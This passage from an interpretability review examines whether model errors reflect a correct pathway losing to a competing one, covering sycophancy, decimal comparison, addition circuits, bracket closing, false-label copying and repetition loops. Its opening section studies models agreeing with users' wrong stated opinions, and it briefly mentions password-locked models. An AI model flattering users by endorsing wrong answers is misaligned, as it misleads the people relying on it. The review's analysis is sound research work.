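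The prompt can also sway a model by stating what the user thinks. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Claims of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, but models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe".

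These rates cover all the questions, including ones that a model could not have answered without the user's suggestion. A model that accepts a suggestion because it has no answer of its own isn't overriding any knowledge. A better measure of overridden knowledge would count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user makes no suggestion.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the right option with the user's choice at each layer. Results for the plain question and the version with the user's opinion were similar in the first ten layers and diverged at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion present, the right answer never gained a strong lead over the user's choice. The paper describes this both as overriding the model's knowledge and as preventing a preference for the right answer from emerging. Only the first description implies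 that the model formed a right answer that was then overridden. The curve fits the second better, though a flat logit-lens curve is weak evidence that no preference formed.

In their causal test, copying an activation from the plain question into the version with an opinion reduced agreement by 36%. But they made the copy at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the activation already contains the answer to the plain question, so the test can't locate the cause.

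*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that models register the error and still agree, and attributes sycophancy and lying to a shared circuit. That would be closer to a competition in which the model's recognition of the error loses out to agreement. The mechanism may also vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion, and found that Gemma 3 12B represented the two in a more unified way than Llama 3.1 8B did.

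### Applying the five tests

None of these results passes all five tests for a lost competition. The study of capital cities did not specify which source the model should use, so the prompt's city counts as the right answer in the table.

| Conflict | Right answer computed on the failing input? | Separable rival? | Does weakening the rival help? | Repair free of added information? | Holds on new inputs? |
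|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities (Yu and colleagues) | Likely, since some heads promote it, but not read out directly | Partly: one memory head | Yes, but the reported repair reverses the head | Yes: one fixed factor | On other capitals, but not on CounterFact |
| "Redefine" prompts (Ortu and colleagues) | Likely: copying heads promote it | Partly: suppression depends on copying | Yes: most errors disappear | Yes: the same two heads for every prompt | Weaker in other subjects and in Llama |
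| Instructed choice of source (Minder and colleagues) | Unknown: it may form only after the choice | Separate retrieval likely, with a shared signal | Not tested: the intervention changes the signal | Yes, apart from stating which source to use | Yes, across datasets and versions of a model |
| False premises (Kim and colleagues) | Often | Copying traced, belief not isolated | No: removing the other heads reduces the lead | Yes: averages replace the removed heads | Similar reasoning heads in several models, but no consistent belief effect |
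| User's wrong opinion (Wang and colleagues) | No clear sign with the logit lens | Not isolated | Not tested | No: the copied activation contains the answer | Similar results in two models |

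## Heuristics against procedures in arithmetic, number comparison and bracket matching

To answer a question such as "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", a model has to work out the answer rather than choose between its memory and the prompt. It could use a *procedure*, a method that gives the right answer on every input of a certain kind, such as comparing two decimals digit by digit from the left. Or it could use a *heuristic*, a rule that works on many inputs but fails on others. A wrong answer may result from the heuristic outweighing the procedure, but this explanation applies only if the model has both.

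### Judging 9.11 larger than 9.8

Several language models released in 2023 and 2024 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Treating the digits after the point as whole numbers produces this error, because 11 is larger than 8. The same order is correct for Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, and for dates, where 9/11 comes after 9/8.

Transluce, a research lab, linked the error on the 9.11 question to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. A *neuron* is one unit of an MLP layer. It has a fixed output vector and an activation that depends on the input, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides automatically written descriptions of every neuron in this model, which let researchers search the neurons by topic.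 A related Transluce tool, which flags groups of active neurons whose topic seems out of place, found both kinds of neurons on the 9.11 question.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that turning these neurons down cut the error rate by 21%, but it doesn't give the rates before and after, so the drop could be 21 percentage points or about a fifth of the errors. Either would be some evidence that the neurons support the wrong answer. But because the question offers only two answers, judging the effect would require a comparison with turning down unrelated neurons.

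Sandoval traces the same error to the format of the prompt. The model answered correctly when the question ended with "Answer:" and wrongly when "Q:" came before it and "A:" after it. It also failed in its official chat format. Sandoval then patched activations from the successful format into the failing "Q:" format. Copying the full output of a layer produced gibberish, but copying only the attention output of layer 10 produced the right answer. Copying the attention output in the other direction made the successful format fail.

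According to Sandoval, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough for the repair, seven were too few, and odd-numbered heads never worked. This is hard to believe because the model adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so there is no obvious reason for training to sort them into odd and even. The paper also contradicts itself, since one chart's caption gives every even-numbered head a 100% success rate when used alone, while the text says that single heads always fail.

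There is also little evidence that the repair works beyond one question. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful trials, but the model always chose the most likely next token, so the trials all repeated the same run. Of five pairs of decimals, only two produced the error in the "Q:" format. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

Both explanations could still be partly right. Suppose the verse and date neurons add 1.2 to the score of "9.11" in both formats, while a comparison pathway adds 2.0 to "9.8" in the successful format and only 0.7 in the failing one.

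| Change to the model | Successful format: lead of "9.8" | Failing format: lead of "9.8" |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Verse and date neurons removed | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Comparison pathway copied from the successful format | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Verse and date neurons copied from the successful format | +0.8 | −0.5 |

In this example, removing the neurons corrects the error even though they are equally active in both formats. Sandoval's measurements are compatible with this, since the neurons that responded to "9.11" had similar activations in the successful and chat formats (1.68 and 1.80 for the most active one). Steering eight neurons towards their values in the successful format didn't help, and Sandoval concludes that the causes of the error can't be separated from correct processing. But because the values were already similar, the test shows only that these neurons don't explain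 the difference between formats. Turning down the verse neurons in each format would be a better test.

Sandoval also reports error rates for other models, from 5% for an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to 95% for an instruction-tuned Pythia model with 160 million. These numbers are unreliable, since ten runs per model cannot produce a rate of 5% or 95%. They also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how current models answer.

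### How language models add

Whether an arithmetic error comes from competition between a heuristic and a procedure depends on how the model produces correct answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to find the neurons that mattered most for each operation. In the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic performance.

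Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. Each neuron added a little to the score of 158, usually along with the scores of many other numbers, and together they gave 158 the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*, and they assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

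To test the idea, researchers removed all the neurons associated with one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because other heuristics also supported the right answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, the representation of a number a is close to

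helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first entry grows with the number, and each value of T adds a circle that the number goes round once every T steps. On the circle with T = 10, for example, a number's position depends only on its last digit.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. Each step on the T = 10 circle is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles sum to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5.

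In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether this representation is a helix by copying a fitted helix into a run with a different first number. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activation. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles, and the evidence for a helix representing the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

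The two accounts overlap because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be taking its input from the T = 10 circle. They differ on whether the neurons together carry out one general operation or contain a large stock of patterns with gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found such gaps, in that some neurons did not respond to all the problems that fitted their pattern. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a 2026 study by an interpretability company, gives some support to the idea of a general operation, because Llama 3.1 8B apparently uses its addition mechanism for more than written sums. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February.

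An attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how approximate and exact information can combine. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths:

| Path | What its features respond to, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Adding a number near 57, then adding a number near 36 to one near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Adding a number that ends in 9, then adding one that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

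Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the paths together produce the right answer. The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. When a user asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's description of a standard procedure is therefore weak evidence that it used that procedure.

### Errors when there may be no sound procedure

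Neither path in the Claude example can find the answer alone. If the approximate path had put the sum near 89 instead of 92, the model would choose 85, which is 4 away from the estimate, over 95, which is 6 away. The error would come from a bad estimate rather than a lost competition, because no separate pathway supports 95 over 85. Fixing it would require a better estimate, since weakening the approximate path would leave the model with no good way to choose between numbers that end in 5.

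Many of GPT-J's errors have this form. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a failure to carry, but they found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more and so required a carry.

They instead attribute the errors to the layers that turn the sum into logits. These layers raise the scores of the right answer and of the numbers 10 above and 10 below it. The model also tends to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why answers 10 too low are more common than answers 10 too high. The same components seem to support the right answer and its closest rivals, so removing them would lower the scores of both. GPT-J may well have represented the right sum, but these errors are not cases of one mechanism losing to another, because there is no separable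 mechanism behind the wrong answers.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of failures by comparing 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more applicable heuristic neurons, but together these neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit, which suggests a weak pathway. The comparison measured only support for the right answer, so it would have missed strong support for a particular wrong one. In Pythia 6.9B, they also found no sign that the heuristics had displaced a different arithmetic mechanism during training.

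*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) traces some addition errors to a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead for a carry. Suppose a model writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9. Whether the tens produce a carry depends on the ones, so a model that looks ahead only to the tens cannot tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. If it has no better method, it lacks the capability to solve this problem reliably, and weakening other components would not give it the information it needs from the ones.

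Competition is more plausible when the model has to choose which operation to perform or which result to report. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that add 4 and 5 push the model towards answering "9" by default. When the prompt contains (4 + 5) * 3, other features indicate that there is another step, so the model uses 9 as an intermediate result and answers 27. If that signal were too weak, the model could answer "9" even though it can compute 27. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues corrected 14 × 7 to 14 + 7 by switching off a multiplication feature, the model could already do both calculations but had selected the wrong one.

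### Closing brackets in code

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, test the competition idea on a task with a definite procedure, closing as many brackets as the code has opened. A typical prompt ends with "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. In all seven models they studied, each run of one to four closing brackets is a single token, so each prompt has one right token and three wrong ones.

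Every model did almost perfectly with one or two brackets, but accuracy with three or four varied widely. To find out why, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and of the relevant MLP neurons at the last position. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it scored the right token highest among the four bracket tokens. They called a mechanism *sound* if its component was correct on at least 70% of prompts in two or more of the four tasks, and *faulty* otherwise.

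Requiring accuracy on two tasks helps exclude components that always favour the same answer. A head that always favours a single closing bracket would score 100% on the one-bracket task without counting anything, but 0% on the other three. Most of the accurate components were accurate on only one task, and some of them may have had a fixed preference of this kind.

In CodeLlama 7B, however, one head in layer 30 of 32 was nearly 100% accurate on all four tasks, better than the full model's average of 96%. It mainly attended to the name of the first function whose bracket was still open. Earlier layers may do some of the counting, but the head's output shows that the model had the right answer in a usable form even on some prompts it got wrong.

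MLP neurons were less flexible. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so it raises the scores of one group of tokens when its activation is positive and another group when it is negative. One CodeLlama neuron's activation averaged −1.04 on one-bracket prompts, which raised the score of a single closing bracket. On four-bracket prompts it averaged +1.29, which raised the score of four closing brackets but also the score of three. Rai and colleagues call this *noisy promotion*.

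Recall and precision were measured for every component. A component promotes a token if it gives that token at least half of the highest score it gives any token. *Recall* is how often the component promotes a token when that token is needed, and *precision* is how often the tokens it promotes are right. Some components had high recall, but none had high precision. Correct predictions therefore seem to come from many components that each raise the right answer slightly more than the wrong ones.

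#### Strengthening the sound heads

Rai and colleagues then developed a steering method called RASTEER. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the components by the number of tasks on which they are accurate.
2. Within each group, rank them by their average F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).
3. Multiply the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on a separate set of examples.

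They strengthened the same heads for all four tasks and at every position in the prompt, so using the method did not require knowing how many brackets were missing. The table shows the accuracy before and after strengthening up to 60 heads.

| Model | Heads accurate on two or more tasks | Three brackets, before | Four brackets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 of 144 | 49% | 0% | About 100% on three, little gain on four |
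| GPT-2 medium | 2 of 384 | 93% | 0% | About 100% on both |
| GPT-2 large | 4 of 720 | 88% | 0% | About 100% on both |
| GPT-2 XL | 4 of 1,200 | 0% | 0% | About 100% on both |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 of 1,024 | 100% | 1% | About 100% on both |
| CodeLlama 7B | 7 of 1,024 | 98% | 87% | About 100% on both |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4 of 1,024 | 100% | 83% | About 100% on both |

In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on three brackets from 0% to 100%, while strengthening 60 neurons had no effect. Accuracy on one and two brackets stayed near 100% in every model, which makes it less likely that the method simply pushed the models towards longer answers.

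This is among the most direct tests of the competition view. Rai and colleagues scaled each head's output by a positive factor of at most 2, so it kept its original direction, unlike the output of the memory head that Yu and colleagues reversed. They also copied nothing from a successful run, so the repair could not have taken the answer from one.

The small factor also reveals how much support the right answer had before the repair. Let g be the direct contribution of the chosen heads to the logit difference, and b the contribution of everything else. If the model is wrong, g + b is negative. Multiplying the heads' outputs by α corrects the answer if

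αg + b > 0, or equivalently g + b/α > 0.

Doubling the chosen heads' contribution therefore has the same effect on the choice between the two answers as halving everything else. With g = 1.0 and b = −1.6, doubling g changes the difference from −0.6 to +0.4. Because α was never more than 2, the heads' original push towards the right answer must have been more than half as strong as the net opposition. This holds only if the contributions add up, and in a real model, strengthening a head also changes the input to later components.

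The arithmetic results help show that strengthening does not always work. Rai and colleagues chose 30 heads in each of three models and tested them on problems with two numbers.

| Operation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% → 0% | 25.4% → 31.7% | 82.3% → 84.3% |
| Subtraction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2.5% | 87.9% → 88.0% |
| Multiplication | 17.5% → 17.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 74.1% → 80.1% |
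| Division | 19.7% → 23.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

GPT-2 XL initially scored 0% on both addition and four-bracket prompts, but strengthening attention heads fixed only the bracket prompts. This is most likely because the model had a working mechanism for brackets but not for addition. Accuracy alone would not have shown whether the model lacked a working mechanism or had one that was losing to a competing mechanism.

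Strengthening the bracket heads also did little harm to general programming ability. With 20 heads strengthened, the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, went from 30.5% to 29.9% in CodeLlama, from 10.4% to 11.0% in Pythia and from 11.6% to 17.1% in Llama 2. The gain in Llama 2 amounts to nine of the benchmark's 164 problems. With more than 20 heads, CodeLlama's and Pythia's results became slightly worse.

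#### What the bracket experiments leave open

Rai and colleagues strengthened the heads that favoured the right answer but never removed the ones they held responsible for the errors. Their results therefore show that some heads supported the right answer, but not that a separable competing mechanism outweighed them. The competing influence could be a single mechanism that favours short bracket sequences, or many unrelated components with small effects. Rai and colleagues describe the problem as too many faulty mechanisms, which is closer to the second possibility. Ablating the components that favour a particular wrong token would help settle this.

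The label "sound" also overstates the reliability of some of the strengthened heads. Only four heads in GPT-2 XL were accurate on two or more tasks, so at least six of the ten that repaired the four-bracket prompts were accurate on at most one. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised four-bracket accuracy to about 100%. The model may have several redundant mechanisms for closing brackets, or its scores may need only a modest shift that many different heads can provide.

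Rai and colleagues compared their method, RASTEER, with one that chose heads by activation patching. The two did about equally well in the larger models, but patching mostly failed to help in the smaller ones. The comparison somewhat favours RASTEER, because patching needs examples that the model gets right, and it had none for four brackets in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, adding five of the heads found by patching to the ten best RASTEER heads reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%. These five heads worked at earlier positions in the prompt and contributed only indirectly to the answer. A head can thus be necessary for a task even though strengthening it causes errors.

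Within each task, the test prompts differed from the training prompts only in a three-digit number that has no effect on the brackets. All the nested brackets came from the same function, "str". Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effectiveness. Code with mixed functions, lists and strings that contain brackets would test whether the strengthened heads can match brackets in general.

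GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium each have one head that is accurate on four brackets, and their 60 highest-ranked heads have similar F1 scores. But strengthening those heads fixed the errors on four-bracket prompts only in GPT-2 medium, and Rai and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

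## Copying a pattern against doing the task

GPT-2 small answers most "Redefine" prompts correctly by copying earlier text, but this copying causes errors when the earlier text is wrong or the task calls for something new. In those cases, copying may have outweighed a pathway that was doing the task, or it may have produced the answer because no such pathway was active.

### How an induction head works

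In the earlier sequence A B C A B, the right continuation is C. An induction head can't find C on its own, because the token C doesn't indicate which token came before it. The induction head depends on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the position after it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
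| Previous token, added by the earlier head | none | A | B | C | A |

At position 5, the current token is B. The induction head attends to position 3, because the added information there is also B, and raises the score of the token at that position, C. Barez and colleagues note that these two kinds of head are enough for this behaviour in a small two-layer model, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

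*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that induction heads also play a major role in *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without further training. On some tasks, they are the mechanism that produces the right answer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on artificial token sequences with a hidden structure. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to guessing, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

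### Demonstrations with wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied what happens when the examples in a prompt are labelled incorrectly. They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item to classify. They used 14 datasets, including film reviews and news topics, and a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. Each prompt had two versions, one with correct labels and one with the labels swapped consistently, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport".

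With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points. As the number of examples grew, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had used for the input's class. With 40 examples, it chose that label twice as often as with none. Confusion alone would have spread the errors over all the wrong labels.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read predictions from each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong labels. In GPT-J, it began to differ between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy then kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones, so when the labels were wrong, stopping early gave better answers than running the whole model. The same happened in the other models, including Llama 2 7B and three models trained to follow instructions.

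To find out which components were responsible, they removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 of 28.

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% | 28.1 |
| MLP layers | 38.0% | 65.8% | 27.9 |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 16.9 |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 16.3 |

The late attention heads account for nearly all of the improvement. But removing them leaves more than half of the gap, so much of the harm from the wrong labels had already occurred by layer 16. Removing late heads raised accuracy with wrong labels from 42.0% to 46.1% in GPT-2 XL, but lowered it slightly in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

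#### Five heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues suspected a variant of the induction head that matches items by class instead of by exact token. Given "beet", such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic" and promote whatever those labels were. They scored each head by

attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other classes) / (number of labels − 1).

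With three equally common classes, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels scores 1/3 − (2/3)/2 = 0. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, were selected using only the toy dataset. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five heads.

Setting the five heads' outputs to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across the 14 datasets, while removing five random heads closed little of it. Removing every head after layer 16 had an effect close to that of removing the five heads, though the averages are calculated differently. Zeroing the five heads lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points.

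This is better evidence of a lost competition than any of the conflicts between memory and prompt. The small loss with correct labels matters most. The five heads should have been copying those labels, so GPT-J evidently had another way to classify the items. The repair also added no information about the answers, and heads chosen on one dataset worked on others.

There is weaker evidence that the model had formed the right answer on the inputs it got wrong. Accuracy was about 10 points higher at layer 16 than at the output, so in at least about a tenth of cases the right label must have ranked first at layer 16 but not at the output. In many of the other failures, it may never have ranked first.

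It is also debatable whether copying the swapped labels is an error, since a prompt that calls every vegetable a sport could be read as redefining the words. Halawi and colleagues tested whether the models read prompts this way by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a dataset of film reviews. If the models were only learning new names for the classes, the middle layers should behave the same with either pair of labels. But stopping early gave better than random accuracy only with the real words. The models were therefore using what the words mean, at least partway through, though this doesn't show what the prompt's writer wanted.

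Prompts with only half the labels wrong avoid this problem because they contain no consistent redefinition. They are also closer to what a careless user might write. These prompts lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 12 points, and removing the five heads recovered only 15% of that loss, so copying by these heads explains less of the drop in this more realistic case.

Other heads may do some of the remaining copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that the five heads identified as induction heads in GPT-2 small account for 60.8% of the model's gain from copying, while a group of 30 heads that includes them accounts for 94.7%. Most of the other 25 have almost no effect when removed alone. Copying could therefore be the whole cause even if the repair is only partial, though a partial repair doesn't show this.

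### Heads that carry the task

If copying competes with doing the task, some other components should represent the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for them with prompts that demonstrate a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Their method has four steps:

1. Record each attention head's average output at the end of prompts with correct examples.
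2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the right answer's probability rises.
4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects across many tasks.

The sum is a *function vector*. In GPT-J, it comes from ten heads. Adding it to the residual stream at layer 9 raised accuracy on prompts with shuffled answers from 39.1% to 90.8%, averaged over six tasks. On prompts with no examples, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 96.5% with shuffled answers and from 8.2% to 83.8% with no examples. These figures cover only questions that the models answer correctly when given ten good examples.

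The model could thus still produce opposites after seeing shuffled examples, but it had lost the signal to do so. This differs from a failure in which a pathway computes the right answer but is outweighed. The function vector also adds information about which task to do, which the failing prompt lacked, so the repair resembles giving the model an instruction. The repair supports the conclusion that the ability was present but inactive, as it may be in a password-locked model.

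*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups barely overlap, and in seven of the models no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But heads that score high on one measure also tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads can also remove some of the task signal.

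Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads while keeping the best function vector heads hurt accuracy on ten-example prompts about as little as removing random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while keeping the best induction heads still hurt accuracy substantially. They attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads matter more than function vector heads in most of the larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models, two of which relied more on induction heads than the third, a standard model, did.

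Copying and doing the task therefore seem to depend on largely separate heads, which is necessary for the two to compete. But Yin and Steinhardt used correct examples, where both groups of heads can support the same answer, so their results don't show which group determines the output when the two support different answers.

The boundary between copying and doing the task is also less clear for the false-label heads in GPT-J. These heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, as the function vector heads do. Some of them could be carrying a mistaken version of the task ("call vegetables sports") instead of copying a word. The function vector heads are mostly in the early and middle layers and the false-label heads in later ones, which suggests that the two groups differ. Comparing the two lists of heads in GPT-J would show how much they overlap.

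Function vectors may also be harder to use in newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they did not make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Induction heads that match single tokens can't explain how a model copies across languages, since a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second type, *concept induction heads*. When a model is about to copy the multi-token word "windowpane", a token induction head attends to the next token, "window", while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where models tend to collect its meaning.

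To separate the two types, Feucht and colleagues patched one head at a time from a run with a repeated sequence into a run without the repetition. A head that made the next random token more likely counted as a token copier. A head that made the second token of an upcoming word more likely counted as a concept copier, because it seemed to carry information about more than the next token. Few heads ranked high on both measures.

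They then gave four models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, and replaced the highest-ranked heads' outputs with averages. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or opposites | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |

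Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. Either route is enough to copy English words, so a model can still copy them if one route is removed.

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and other phrases moved or disappeared. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same purpose. The concept route produced these errors by filling in for the disabled token route, not by outweighing it. The output alone would not have revealed the difference.

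Concept heads also differ in function from function vector heads, which carry the task. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of each group from one translation prompt into another. Patching the concept heads changed the word being translated, and patching the function vector heads changed the output language. A translation error could therefore come from the wrong meaning or the wrong task, and each would need a different repair.

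### Continuing a pattern against instructions

A prompt can also ask a model to break a pattern. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Of 99 entries, 11 won prizes, and four of those involve a repeated or familiar pattern:

- Pattern Match Suppression asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and supplies "A, B, A, B, A,". The right answer is A.
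- Repetitive Algebra gives many worked examples with the same answer as the final question, except that the last example has a different answer. Copying the most recent answer is wrong.
- Memo Trap asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Models tend to finish with "fonder".
- Resisting Correction asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models tend to correct it.

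Copying from the prompt conflicts with the task in only the first two cases. "Fonder" comes from memory, and in Resisting Correction the task is to copy, but the model's expectations about normal English override the copying. This last failure was worse in some models trained to follow instructions.

Most of the larger models scored zero on Pattern Match Suppression. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so these models must have consistently preferred to continue the pattern. McKenzie and colleagues mention induction heads as the likely mechanism but did not look inside the models. They suggest that the smallest models sometimes succeeded because they were worse at picking up the pattern.

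Their general explanation for such tasks has three stages. Small models can do neither the real task nor an easier "distractor" task, such as continuing the pattern. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they are reliably wrong. Larger models eventually learn the real task. On this account, medium-sized models fail because they lack a capability. Competition could also explain the same scores if these models could already follow the instruction but the pattern had more influence on their output.

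Removing the model's induction heads could show whether it has a pathway for the instruction. If it does, it should then choose A after "ending unexpectedly" and still choose B when the prompt asks for an ordinary alternating sequence. If it doesn't, the instruction should make no difference to its choice.

Later results fit both explanations. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the 11 tasks. A single worked example made the trend flat or U-shaped on all of them. One example is unlikely to teach a new skill, which favours the view that some models already had the ability, but a flat trend can also mean that models fail at every size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested more recent models with different amounts of written reasoning. With more reasoning, most improved on most of the tasks, including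 Claude Sonnet 4 on Pattern Match Suppression. Writing out the instruction's consequences could strengthen a weak pathway or supply a step that the model could not do without writing it out.

### Repetition that does not stop

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they run out of space. Each repetition gives an induction head another match, so a loop can sustain itself. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways such loops start. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most likely next token. The output fell into a cycle in 82% of cases. They then prompted the models with each repeated phrase written twice, which led to the same loop by explicit copying.

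The output was identical, but Pythia 1.4B produced it with partly different heads. Some heads pushed towards the loop in both conditions, though after ordinary text they became fully active only once the phrase had appeared twice. One head in layer 8 pushed towards the loop after ordinary text and against it after the copied prompt.

The amount of opposition also differed between the two conditions. After the copied prompt, several heads favoured a token that would have broken the cycle, and their opposition grew with each repetition. This looks like a competition that copying wins. After ordinary text, many heads weakly supported the loop and none significantly opposed it, so the models may have repeated themselves for lack of another continuation. Mahaut and Franzon cite earlier work that treats repetition as a fallback for uncertain models, but their models were highly confident from the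 start of the natural loops, which doesn't fit that account well. Mahaut and Franzon compared the loop with only the most likely alternative and did not remove any heads.

Induction heads are probably not the only components involved. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that the distribution of repetition-associated MLP neurons across layers partly matches that of induction heads in Gemma 2B, but found no strong match in Pythia or LLaMA. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that activating certain features increased repetition, more in GPT-2 small than in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B.

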